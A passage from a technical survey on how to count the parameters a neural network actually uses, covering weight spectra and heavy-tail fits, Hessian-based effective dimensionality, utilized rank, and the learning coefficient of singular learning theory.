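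The corrected plot is weak evidence that the head uses most of its space. If the largest value is about 10, as that reader estimated, an exponential decline to 0.6 gives a stable rank of about 12, and 26 components hold 90% of the sum of squares. An untrained head would also pass the test more easily than the trained one because its spectrum is flatter, so flatness cannot show that a head is using its dimensions. For a 1,024×64 matrix of independent random numbers, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives a ratio of about $(32+8)/(32-8) = 5/3$ between the largest and smallest singular values. The nonzero singular values of a product of two such matrices therefore differ by a factor of at most about $(5/3)^2 \approx 2.8$, compared with about 17 in the trained head.

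### Martin and Mahoney's classes of spectra

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney make the best-known case for smooth decline, in work that began with *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019) treats a trained matrix as noise plus signal and sorts the spectra of $W^\top W$, whose eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of $W$, into six classes. The table lists the classes from weakest signal to strongest, except for the last, a degenerate case that Martin and Mahoney attribute to excessive regularization.

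| Class | Shape of the spectrum |
|---|---|
| Random-like | Fits the Marchenko–Pastur law |
| Bleeding-out | Some values lie just beyond the edge of the bulk |
| Bulk and spikes | Clear outliers lie well beyond the bulk |
| Bulk-decay | The upper edge of the bulk smears out towards the large values |
| Heavy-tailed | No good edge; a power law describes the large values better |
| Rank collapse | Many values are zero |

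Martin and Mahoney's example of a network with a cut-off is LeNet5, a 1998 design that they retrained to recognise handwritten digits. In a 2,450×500 matrix from this network, the Marchenko–Pastur law fitted the eigenvalues up to about 3.5. A few more lay between 3.5 and 5, and clear outliers reached almost 25. For a 4,096×1,000 matrix from AlexNet, the best Marchenko–Pastur curve fitted badly, and they could not locate an edge by eye. They report similar results for all the larger networks they examined, and conclude that no scale separates signal from noise in such networks.

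Changing the batch size also moved one small network, a reduced AlexNet, through the classes. With batches of 250 training examples, one of its weight matrices stayed random-like. With batches of 32 the matrix had distinct outliers, and with batches of two it came close to the heavy-tailed class. Accuracy on new images rose as the batches shrank.

In the heavy-tailed class, the number of eigenvalues near a large value $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. The "tail" here is the tail of the histogram, which holds the large singular values, and not the small values at the end of the ranked list. The exponent $\alpha$ is another way to state the rate of decline. If the $i$-th singular value is $i^{-g}$, its square is $i^{-2g}$, and $\lambda^{-1/(2g)}$ eigenvalues are at least $\lambda$. Differentiating this count gives a density proportional to $\lambda^{-1-1/(2g)}$, so

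$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{1}{2g}, \qquad \text{and the count above } t \text{ is } t^{-2(\alpha - 1)}.$$

The spectrum $1/\sqrt{i}$ has $\alpha = 2$. Martin and Mahoney fitted $\alpha \approx 2.25$ to the AlexNet matrix. With that exponent, halving the threshold multiplies the count by about 5.7 as long as the power law holds.

A smaller $\alpha$ means that the ranked singular values decline more steeply and fewer components are strong. For a thousand singular values that follow a power law throughout, the stable rank is 7.5 at $\alpha = 2$ and 149 at $\alpha = 4$. The exponent therefore indicates how concentrated a matrix is, although it gives no definite number of components.

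### Predicting quality without data

In Martin and Mahoney's theory, better networks have a smaller $\alpha$ because training has put more of the data's correlations into their weights. If so, one could judge a network from its weights alone. Martin, Peng and Mahoney tested this on hundreds of published models in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020). Their main measure, weighted alpha, multiplies each layer's $\alpha$ by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages the products over the layers. The table compares weighted alpha with the average logarithm of the largest eigenvalue alone. Each figure is an $R^2$, the share of the variation in test error that a straight-line fit explains.

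| Series of image classifiers | Models | Largest eigenvalue alone | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The exponent helps in the two ResNet series but not in the other two. Three of the four series contain only four to six models, which is a small number for comparing such high figures. Weighted alpha also includes the largest eigenvalue, so part of its success does not come from the rate of decline.

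The plain average of $\alpha$ predicts less well within a series of good models, but Martin and colleagues recommend it for detecting badly trained ones. They compare GPT with GPT2-small, a language model of the same design that OpenAI trained on more and better data. Some layers of GPT had exponents as high as 12, while those of GPT2-small stayed at or below 6. Weighted alpha should be lower for the better model, but it was 7.0 for GPT and 9.6 for GPT2-small. Among the larger GPT-2 models, the plain average barely changed as size increased, going from 3.82 to 3.97 to 3.81. Martin and colleagues also warn against using these measures to compare networks of very different designs.

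Other features of the weights predict quality too. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) used simple weight statistics, without power-law fits, to rank small image classifiers and reached an $R^2$ above 0.98. Its predictors had to be trained on a large collection of networks with known accuracy, which $\alpha$ does not require. Still, a correlation between $\alpha$ and accuracy does not establish that the spectrum follows a power law, let alone that $\alpha$ measures how many parameters a network uses.

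In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) try to derive the exponent's role from statistical physics. They hold that a layer has learned ideally when $\alpha = 2$, and that one with $\alpha$ below 2 may be overfitted. In large, well-trained networks, they find exponents between 2 and 6 for 80–90% of layers. They also derive a second condition for ideal learning, which is that the eigenvalues in the power-law tail (the large ones) multiply to 1. For example, the eigenvalues 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 meet this condition. They report that the two conditions agree well in a small three-layer network and in large published models.

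This second condition brings back a cut-off. Martin and Hinrichs hold that the components in the tail are the ones that let the network generalize, and these can be counted. However, the count depends on the scale of the matrix. Doubling every entry multiplies each eigenvalue by four, which would raise the product of the five eigenvalues above from 1 to 1,024. The condition is therefore meaningful only once the scale is fixed, whereas $\alpha$ does not depend on scale.

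### The dispute over power laws

Thamm and colleagues, whose tests of randomness support the outlier view, also tested whether the large singular values follow power laws. A power law is a straight line on a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the eigenvalue, so they measured the slope along this plot with the Hill estimator and looked for a stretch where it stayed constant. In the third dense layer of VGG19, the estimated exponent was about one for mid-sized values and about two for the largest, so a single exponent cannot describe the curve.

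They then formally tested eight spectra. For each, they fitted a power law, generated 2,500 artificial samples from it, and checked how often a sample fitted worse than the real eigenvalues did. They also compared the power law with a truncated one, which adds a factor that makes very large values rarer. They rejected the plain power law for six of the eight spectra. Five failed the fit test, with p-values below 0.002. The sixth, from the VGG19 layer, narrowly passed with a p-value of 0.059, but the truncated law was clearly better. The other two spectra came from a convolutional layer in a small network and the last dense layer of AlexNet.

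These results conflict less with Martin and Mahoney's than they appear to. Martin and Mahoney compared the power law with other curves, such as the exponential and the log-normal, and found that either a plain or a truncated power law fitted best. Thamm and colleagues tested whether the power law fits well, since the best of several curves can still fit badly. All eight of their spectra come from image classifiers, so their results don't show whether the same is true of language models.

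A power-law fit needs a starting point, the smallest eigenvalue that counts as part of the tail. Martin and Hinrichs suggest that critics who found no power law failed to estimate this point and $\alpha$ together. That does not seem to explain the results of Thamm and colleagues, who used the same standard fitting procedure and software as Martin and Hinrichs and list a separate starting point for every layer. Martin and Hinrichs illustrate a good fit with the third dense layer of VGG19, but Thamm and colleagues found that the truncated law fits this layer clearly better. Martin and Hinrichs's own plot for the layer has two starting points that fit almost equally well and give different exponents, and they say such near-ties are not uncommon. This approach therefore still requires choosing a threshold, which is now the point where the tail begins.

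The exact curve matters less for counting parameters than what both sides accept. Thamm and colleagues agree that the histograms have heavy tails, with many large singular values, and a truncated power law, like a true one, has no gap. But if the spectrum is not a true power law, one exponent no longer gives the count at every threshold. Thamm and colleagues regard the fitted $\alpha$ as a heuristic for comparing spectra. Even a perfect fit would describe only the singular values above its starting point, so it could not show whether the network uses the smaller ones.

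### A network whose spectrum can be calculated

Nobody knows what spectrum the weight matrices of a real network should have. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* by studying networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. In their main example, each hidden neuron squares a weighted sum of $d$ inputs, and the network outputs the sum of these squares. The output depends on the weight matrix $W$ only through a matrix $S$, which equals $W^\top W$ up to a constant, so the eigenvalues of $S$ are proportional to squared singular values of $W$.

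A target network of the same kind produces the training labels, with random noise added. The eigenvalues of the target's matrix are proportional to $i^{-\gamma}$, so they have no cut-off. The second network learns from $n$ examples with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. That sum is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues of $S$, and penalizing it sets many of them to exactly zero. A penalty on the squares of the eigenvalues would shrink the small ones without removing them.

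The learned spectrum follows from the target's in two steps. Label noise and the shortage of data act like a random symmetric matrix of strength $\delta$ added to the target's matrix. Weight decay then subtracts a fixed amount $a$ from every eigenvalue and replaces negative results with zero. By itself, the noise has eigenvalues spread between $-2\delta$ and $2\delta$. A target eigenvalue $s$ emerges from the noise only if it exceeds $\delta$, and the network learns it as

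$$\max\left(0,\; s + \frac{\delta^2}{s} - a\right).$$

The values in the table were calculated from this rule with $\delta = 1$. In practice, changing the weight decay also changes $\delta$, but holding $\delta$ fixed makes the effect of $a$ easier to see.

| Target eigenvalue | Learned, $a = 1$ | Learned, $a = 2$ | Learned, $a = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 2.0 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
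| 1.5 | 1.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.8 | hidden in the noise | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | a fifth of all eigenvalues, up to 1 | 0 | 0 |

With weak decay, the network recovers three of the target's components, but about 20% of all its eigenvalues are learned noise. In a 1,000-dimensional problem, that would be nearly 200 components, so most of the nonzero eigenvalues would be noise. Strong decay removes the noise but also removes two of the target's components. At $a = 2\delta$, the decay is just strong enough to remove the noise.

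Defilippis and colleagues show that the error on new data can be divided in the same way. Overfitting is the surviving noise, measured by the sum of the squared eigenvalues in the bulk. Underfitting is the sum of the squared target eigenvalues that the network missed. The remaining error comes from components that the network learned with the wrong strength or a tilted direction. Unless the noise in the bulk is negligible, the best weight decay is about the amount that removes the bulk, since any more would also remove real components.

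Varying the amount of data and weight decay produces most of the classes that Martin and Mahoney described. With strong decay and little data, every eigenvalue is zero. As the data increase, more and more outliers appear above the zeros, until the spectrum shows the whole power law of the target. With weak decay, outliers appear above a bulk of noise. As the data increase, the error falls, then rises as the network starts to fit the noise, peaks when $n$ is around $d^2$, and falls again. The number of outliers keeps growing while the error rises, so a network with more learned components is not always better.

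These results partly support both sides of the dispute. In several of these regimes, the outliers contain everything useful that the network has learned, consistent with the outlier view. But the target has no cut-off, and the edge in the learned spectrum reflects how much of the target could be learned from the available data. With weak decay and $\gamma = 1$, four times as much data produces twice as many outliers before the error starts to rise. The number of outliers therefore depends on the task, data and training together, and doesn't measure how many components the task itself has.

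The model only partly explains heavy tails in real networks. The conditions that Defilippis and colleagues give imply that the full power law emerges only when $n$ is much larger than $d^{2\gamma+1}$. For $\gamma = 1$ and 100 inputs, that means far more than a million examples to learn a symmetric matrix with 5,050 free entries, whereas large networks often have more parameters than examples. The analysis also requires $\gamma > 1/2$. Since $\alpha = 1 + 1/\gamma$ in this model, the exponent must be below 3, but the GPT-2 models average nearly 4. Finally, the formulas extend equations beyond the range in which mathematicians have proved them, although simulations with 100 to 800 inputs agree closely with the predictions.

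### Why heavy tails might be common

Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, identify three causes that would apply to many networks and can act independently: correlations in the data, less randomness in the optimizer late in training, and eigenvectors that are less random than those of an unstructured matrix. They do not think data alone can be responsible, because networks of different designs trained on the same data have different exponents.

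The third cause works through the repulsion between eigenvalues, which comes from a factor $|\lambda_i - \lambda_j|$ for every pair in the probability of a set of eigenvalues and keeps the spectrum of an ordinary random matrix compact. Hodgkinson and colleagues weaken this factor to

$$|\lambda_i - \lambda_j|^{\kappa/N},$$

where $N$ is the number of eigenvalues and $\kappa$ measures how unstructured the matrix is. As $\kappa$ grows without limit, the spectrum approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law. As $\kappa$ shrinks, the tail of large values gets heavier.

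They estimate $\kappa$ for a matrix that compares how a network's outputs on different examples respond to changes in its parameters. With 1,000 examples and 10 outputs, this matrix has 10,000 rows. If it has no special structure, $\kappa$ is 10,000. If each of its eigenvectors combines one pattern over examples with one over outputs, $\kappa$ is about 100, and if the matrix is diagonal, $\kappa$ is zero. Structure can therefore produce a heavy tail even when no entry of the matrix is unusually large. This fits trained networks, whose spectra have heavy tails although their weights do not.

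The derivation for weight matrices covers a network's final linear layer and predicts a truncated power law. Thamm and colleagues found that this form fit two of their eight spectra better than a plain power law did, and that neither form was clearly better for the other six. Hodgkinson and colleagues also match their curves to the spectra of a reduced AlexNet trained with different batch sizes, from the random-like class to the heavy-tailed one. They acknowledge that other distributions, including the log-normal, can be impossible to tell from a power law in practice, so a good match only modestly supports the mechanism.

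The gaps between singular values are a more direct test of this explanation, and they count against it. With $\kappa = 1.9$, one of the fitted values, and 300 eigenvalues, the exponent on each pair is about 0.006 instead of 1. Taken literally, an exponent that small means that the eigenvalues hardly repel one another and near-ties are common. Thamm and colleagues tested the gaps and found no excess of near-ties, even in dense layers of AlexNet and VGG19 whose large singular values have heavy tails. Hodgkinson and colleagues present their formula as an approximation to the overall shape of a spectrum, and it may work as one, but weak repulsion is unlikely to be the reason for the heavy tails in those layers.

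## The view that parameters must be counted by their effect on the loss

A third view is that a parameter counts to the extent that changing it raises the loss. On this view, parameters cannot be counted from the weight matrix alone, which is all that counting outliers and fitting a rate of decline use.

### Two ways for singular values to mislead

Suppose one component of a matrix has singular value 10 and another has singular value 0.1. Any measure of effective rank that discounts weak components gives more weight to the first. But if the layer's inputs vary by only 0.01 along the first component's input direction and by 10 along the second's, the first changes the output by $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$ and the second by $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, so deleting the first would disturb the output less.

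The other failure arises between layers. Many networks use the ReLU, a nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 therefore leaves the network's function unchanged.

The spectra do change, however. Suppose a network has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two outputs, and both weight matrices are the identity. Each matrix has singular values 1 and 1, and a stable rank of 2. If we multiply one neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the incoming matrix has singular values 10 and 1, the outgoing matrix has 1 and 0.1, and both stable ranks are 1.01. The count almost halves, although the network computes the same function. The gated MLPs in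 many current language models allow the same rescaling between the up-projection and the down-projection, because the up-projection's output is only multiplied by the gate's output.

Weight decay limits this freedom in practice. Its penalty on a neuron is smallest when the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares, so training favours one balanced version of the network. But the singular values then partly reflect the penalty, and a different penalty would give different singular values for the same function.

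### Parameters that the data determine

Statisticians counted parameters by their effect on the loss long before large language models existed. Let $h$ be an eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss summed over all training examples. If the loss is quadratic near its minimum, moving a distance $x$ from the minimum along the eigenvector for $h$ raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$. Weight decay adds a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}aw^2$, where $w$ is the position along that direction. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior belief that weights are near zero, and $a$ is the strength of that belief.

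If the data alone would put the parameter at $w^*$, training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}h(w - w^*)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}aw^2,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{h}{h+a}\,w^*.$$

The fraction $h/(h+a)$ is the share of the data's preferred value that survives the penalty. It is also the share of the prior uncertainty that the data remove, since the variance falls from $1/a$ to $1/(h+a)$. Adding up the fractions over all directions gives the effective number of parameters:

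$$\gamma = \sum_i \frac{h_i}{h_i + a}.$$

In the early 1990s, MacKay's *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* used this sum to count the parameters determined by the data rather than by the prior. Moody's *The Effective Number of Parameters* derived a similar count from how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. For $n$ examples with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected gap in squared error is approximately $2\sigma^2 p_{\text{eff}}/n$, where $p_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of parameters. As weight decay increases, $p_{\text{eff}}$ falls towards zero.

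The sum works without a gap between large and small eigenvalues. With prior strength $a = 1$, eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 contribute 0.99, 0.91, 0.50, 0.09 and 0.01, totaling 2.5 parameters. If a model has a million parameters and its $i$-th eigenvalue is $10{,}000/i^2$, exactly 100 eigenvalues are at least as large as $a$, but the sum is about 157, and half of it comes from eigenvalues smaller than $a$. A small change in $a$ changes the total only slightly.

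The total still depends on scale. Quadrupling $a$ reduces it to 78, and quadrupling the amount of data, which multiplies every eigenvalue by four, raises it to 314. But the scale here is the strength of the penalty relative to the data, and a threshold on singular values has no such meaning.

This count can also be very different from the rank of a matrix. For a single linear layer trained on squared error, the second derivative with respect to two weights in the same row is the sum, over the examples, of the product of their two inputs. For weights in different rows it is zero. The eigenvalues of the Hessian therefore depend only on the inputs, not on the layer's singular values. If the inputs vary strongly along 20 directions and hardly at all along the others, a layer with 1,000 outputs has about 20,000 well-determined parameters, even if the learned matrix has rank one, because $\gamma$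 also counts parameters that the data determine to be zero.

For nonlinear models the formula is an approximation, and Moody's own experiment showed that it can be a poor one. Moody fitted a sum of three S-shaped curves to sets of 50 noisy points and calculated the effective number of parameters from the actual gap between training and test error. The simple formula matched this number only when weight decay was very strong. A fuller formula that allows for the model's curvature matched it within experimental error.

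Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) brought the idea back to deep learning in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, where they called the sum "effective dimensionality". They trained image classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. As width grew, the error on test images fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called double descent. Once the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, effective dimensionality rose and fell with the test error, while the number of parameters only increased. Among networks with the same training error, wide and shallow ones tended to have higher effective dimensionality and higher test error than deeper ones.

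Maddox and colleagues also proved that when a Bayesian linear model has $k$ parameters and only $n < k$ observations, at least $k - n$ directions in parameter space remain exactly as uncertain as they were before the data. When they moved the parameters of deep networks along the flattest directions of the Hessian, predictions hardly changed on training or test images. This is better evidence than a small singular value that those directions are unused, because it concerns the whole network's output.

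However, using the Hessian does not solve the rescaling problem. Suppose one active neuron has incoming weight $w_1$ and outgoing weight $w_2$, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$. At $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so with $a = 1$ the count is 0.67. Changing the weights to $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$ leaves the function the same, but the eigenvalues become 100.01 and 0, and the count rises to 0.99. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge the problem and compare only networks with the same parameterization.

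### Weighting a matrix by its inputs

The first failure, in which inputs vary far more in some directions than in others, has a simpler remedy. Let $C$ be the activation covariance, the matrix that records how a layer's inputs vary and vary together over real data, and suppose that the inputs have mean zero. Replacing $W$ with another matrix $B$ changes the layer's output by an average squared amount of

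$$\left\|(W - B)\,C^{1/2}\right\|_F^2,$$

where $C^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix whose square is $C$, and the norm is the Frobenius norm. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the rank-$k$ matrix that least disturbs the output comes from truncating the SVD of $WC^{1/2}$, then undoing the weighting. In the earlier example, the singular values of 10 and 0.1 become weighted values of 0.1 and 1, which are the amounts by which the two components move the output. A component with a small singular value can matter a lot if its input direction is one along which the activations vary strongly.

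The weighting also solves half of the rescaling problem. If someone scales up a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and scales down its outgoing weights by the same factor, the neuron's activations grow by that factor, so the weighted spectrum of the outgoing matrix stays the same. The incoming matrix needs a second weighting, for how strongly the network's output responds to each neuron. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show that parameters become free to vary if a layer's activations are linearly dependent, or if the gradients passed back to it are. They also identify a further source of freedom in ReLUs that are active on exactly the same examples.

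Garg, Koguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks*, used a related method on image classifiers. They ran data through each layer, found the directions in which its inputs and outputs varied most, and projected the weight matrix onto those directions. For each layer, they searched for the fewest directions that kept the accuracy loss from each projection within a set tolerance, usually 0.1%. The rank of the projected matrix is the layer's "utilized rank". They then briefly retrained the reduced networks to recover the lost accuracy.

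The table gives their results for several networks trained on ImageNet. The second column counts the singular values that hold 99.99% of the sum of squares in the original matrices. Both rank columns show averages over layers, as shares of full rank.

| Network | Rank of original weights | Utilized rank | Parameters kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 94% | 35% | 48% |
| ViT-L/16 | 81% | 20% | 25% |
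| DeiT-Small | 98% | 74% | 89% |
| Swin-Small | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| ResNet50 | 99% | 60% | 83% |

All four vision transformers that Garg and colleagues tested, including the two standard ViT models, used between 20% and 35% of their rank. In one layer of VGG11, an older classifier, they could keep only about 200 of 1,024 input directions without losing accuracy, even though the projected matrix's entries were far from the original's. So a matrix can contain a lot that makes no difference on real inputs.

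The utilized rank depends on the training data as well as the design. A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet used 35% of its rank, while one with weights from broader pretraining used 69%. On CIFAR-10, enlarging a VGG network from 9 million to 20 million parameters left about 2.5 million in use.

These counts also depend on how much loss is tolerated per projection. For ViT-B/16, a tolerance of 0.01% kept 76% of the parameters, 0.1% kept 48%, and 0.5% kept 31%, with a final drop in accuracy of less than one percentage point. The losses add up, so in a 50-layer network with two projections per layer, a tolerance of 0.1% could lower accuracy by ten percentage points before retraining. Because retraining changes the remaining weights, the results show how small a network can do the task, which may be smaller than the part the original network was using.

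### The learning coefficient

Counts based on the Hessian assume that the loss is quadratic near its minimum, which is often false for neural networks. Suppose a linear neuron with incoming weight $w_1$ and outgoing weight $w_2$ has to output zero, and its loss is $(w_1w_2)^2$. The loss is zero wherever either weight is zero, so the minima form a cross. Every second derivative is zero at the centre of the cross, so a Hessian-based count is zero there, although most nearby settings of the weights raise the loss.

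Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, counts parameters by volume instead. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of parameter space near a minimum in which the loss exceeds its lowest value by less than $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume behaves like $\epsilon^\lambda$, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient:

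$$\lambda = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\; \epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon).$$

If the loss is quadratic in $d$ parameters, they must lie in a region whose width in each direction is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ for the loss to stay within $\epsilon$ of its minimum. Its volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$, and the number of effective parameters is $2\lambda$. A parameter that does not affect the loss adds nothing to the exponent. If the loss is $w^4$, the allowed interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, and $w$ counts as half a parameter. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, a tutorial on the theory, uses this case to explain how a dimension can be fractional. The two weights of the cross together count as one parameter.

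The volume matters because a Bayesian learner with $n$ examples assigns most of its probability to parameters whose average loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum. When $\lambda$ is smaller, more of these parameters remain as $n$ grows. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule for comparing models, gives a model with $d$ parameters a penalty of $(d/2)\log n$. Watanabe's version replaces $d/2$ with $\lambda$, so a network with more parameters than examples can still have a low penalty. Rescaling a ReLU neuron does not change $\lambda$, because stretching one weight and shrinking another by fixed factors does not change how the volume depends on $\epsilon$.

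### The exact count for a product of two matrices

Aoyagi and Watanabe found the exact learning coefficient for a product of two matrices, the case closest to the spectra of earlier sections. Suppose the product is an $n \times n$ matrix of rank $r$, and its two factors meet in an inner dimension $H$, which may be larger than $r$. If the inputs vary in every direction and $H + r \le 2n$, their formula for the effective parameters simplifies to

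$$2\lambda = s(2n - s), \qquad s = \frac{H + r}{2},$$

plus a quarter if $H + r$ is odd. This is the usual count of free parameters in a rank-$s$ matrix, but with $s$ halfway between the rank that the product has and the rank that it could have. For larger $H$, the count stays at $n^2$.

Each attention head in the first section has $n = 768$ and $H = 64$, so its two matrices store 98,304 numbers. The table compares the two counts for a product of this size, treated as a standalone linear network.

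| Rank of the learned product | Free parameters, $r(2n-r)$ | Effective parameters, $2\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 94,208 | 94,208 |
| 32 | 48,128 | 71,424 |
| 0 | 0 | 48,128 |

The counts agree when the product uses the whole inner dimension, but when it uses half, the rank formula gives only about two-thirds of the effective parameters, even though the spectrum has a perfect gap after the 32nd value. Each unused inner dimension has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights. It contributes nothing as long as one set is zero, so the other set is free. The data still hold the first set at zero, so those weights count as effective parameters, as in the linear layer above. Each unused dimension therefore adds roughly half its stored parameters to the effective count.

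### Bounds and estimates for other networks

Few networks have a formula this simple. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives bounds for one more family and notes that methods of wide use remain limited. The Hessian provides bounds for the rest. If the loss has $d$ parameters and its Hessian at a minimum has rank $d_1$, then

$$d_1 \;\le\; 2\lambda \;\le\; \frac{d + d_1}{2}.$$

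Each direction with nonzero curvature counts as a full parameter, because higher-order terms are too small near the minimum to cancel the quadratic one. In a direction with no curvature, the lowest-order term cannot be cubic, because the loss would then fall below its minimum on one side. The loss therefore grows no faster than $w^4$ near the minimum, so the direction adds at most half a parameter.

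For the product of rank 32 in the table, the Hessian has rank 48,128 at the minimum where the spare weights in both factors are zero. This gives bounds of 48,128 and 73,216, and the exact value of 71,424 is close to the upper one. Counting nonzero eigenvalues would miss about a third of the effective parameters. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann derived exact formulas for the Hessian's rank in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers. In real networks many eigenvalues are small but not zero, so even applying the bounds requires deciding which ones to treat as zero.

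One can also estimate $\lambda$ by sampling. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, describe the usual method, which takes a trained network and lets its parameters wander nearby under noisy gradient steps. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\text{average loss while wandering} - \text{loss at the start}\right),$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the gradient resists the noise. If the noise is large, the parameters drift further and the average loss rises, but $\beta$ is smaller by the same proportion. A quadratic direction contributes ½ and a quartic one ¼, which matches the definition by volume. Researchers have measured the coefficient in this way in small networks.

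### Counting at a finite scale

The definition of $\lambda$ takes $\epsilon$ to zero, so in a real network a parameter that changes the loss by one part in a trillion counts as much as one the network could not work without. Bushnaq and colleagues add two objections. First, $\lambda$ is not properly defined away from a minimum of the loss, and training often stops before reaching one. Second, two networks with the same loss may compute different functions, so a count based on the training loss can treat a parameter as free even though changing it alters what the network does.

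They therefore propose a "behavioral loss", which is the average squared difference between the outputs of the changed network and those of the original. It is zero at the trained parameters, so these are always at a minimum. They also stop at a chosen $\epsilon$ instead of taking the limit:

$$N_{\text{eff}}(\epsilon) = 2\epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon).$$

The paper's example is a single parameter with loss $c^2w^2 + w^4$, where $c$ is small. The two terms are equal at $w = c$, so the quadratic term matters only when $\epsilon$ is around $c^4$ or less. The paper gives the crossover as $c^{1/4}$, which appears to be a slip. With $c = 0.1$, the parameter counts as 0.50 at $\epsilon = 1$, 0.67 at $\epsilon = 0.0002$ and 0.99 at $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, while the Hessian's rank is 1 throughout.

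How to choose $\epsilon$ remains an open problem. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing it based on the research question. For example, someone who trains several networks on the same task from different random starts could use the variation between them as the scale below which differences are noise.

Practical estimates already have a built-in finite scale. Chen and Murfet show, under assumptions about how a language model's gradients respond to its training text, that estimates of $\lambda$ are insensitive to patterns in the text below a certain strength. The estimate then describes a simplified version of the data, and $\beta$ controls how much detail it includes. This explains why sampling gives stable results for networks that are not at an exact minimum. It also means the estimate need not be close to the theoretical limit.

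### How much data the limit requires

Vaintrob (2026), in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, argues that the limit says little about real networks, even in a case chosen to suit singular learning theory (SLT). The example has one input $x$, drawn from a normal distribution, and 128 neurons:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{128} a_j \tanh(b_j x).$$

The network has 256 parameters, and its task is to output zero for every input. It does so whenever all the outgoing weights $a_j$ are zero, whatever the values of the 128 incoming weights $b_j$. The learning coefficient is therefore at most 64, and Vaintrob took 64 to be its exact value.

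To handle finite data, Vaintrob writes $f$ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a fixed series of increasingly wiggly curves. The loss is the sum of their squared coefficients. Because tanh is very smooth, the squared coefficients shrink quickly, roughly as $e^{-\pi\sqrt{k}}$ for the $k$-th curve when the incoming weights are no larger than 1, and only odd values of $k$ appear. With $n$ examples, curves that contribute well below $1/n$ to the loss have no noticeable effect. With a million examples, about ten curves matter, so the network has at most about ten effective parameters. By this estimate, reaching the supposed limit of $2\lambda = 128$ would take 128 curves and about $6 \times 10^{21}$ examples.

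Vaintrob also estimated the coefficient by sampling at different scales. The estimate grew roughly as the square of $\log n$, as does the number of relevant curves. Vaintrob cautions that such sampling is hard to get right when it must resolve very small differences in loss.

But the theoretical value of 64 was wrong. Gerraty, who works on singular learning theory at the University of Melbourne, raised the problem, and Vaintrob accepted that the true value is much lower. When the incoming weights are also small, tanh is nearly a straight line and the higher curves almost vanish, so more combinations of weights give a low loss. Letting the incoming weights shrink along with $\epsilon$ gives a learning coefficient of at most about 5.7, or 11 effective parameters.

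This correction weakens the example considerably. By the same rough calculation, about 12 curves are enough to reach the lower value, and they matter once there are about 3.5 million examples. The count could not reach its limit with less data than that, and the actual requirement may be higher, but this minimum is not astronomical. The objection is stronger for larger tanh networks. With 10,000 neurons, the bound on $\lambda$ is about 50, and reaching it would take at least $10^{19}$ examples.

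Gerraty also disputes that the problem is general. In a two-layer linear network, the learning coefficient stops growing once the hidden layer is wide enough, and the same can happen with ReLUs, so the amount of data needed to reach the limit may not grow with width. Vaintrob agrees about linear networks and accepts that the limit describes models with about 20 parameters, but expects larger nonlinear networks trained on realistic data to be far from it.

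Vaintrob does not object to the sampling estimates themselves, which measure how much room the parameters have at a given scale, whatever the limit may be. In practice, this means that the same trained weights have different numbers of effective parameters at different loss scales, so a count must be reported with its scale. Bushnaq and colleagues reached the same conclusion by another route. A count of singular values also needs a threshold, but a loss scale specifies how large a change in the network's behaviour to ignore.

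## Whether the shape of the spectrum comes from the data or from the training method

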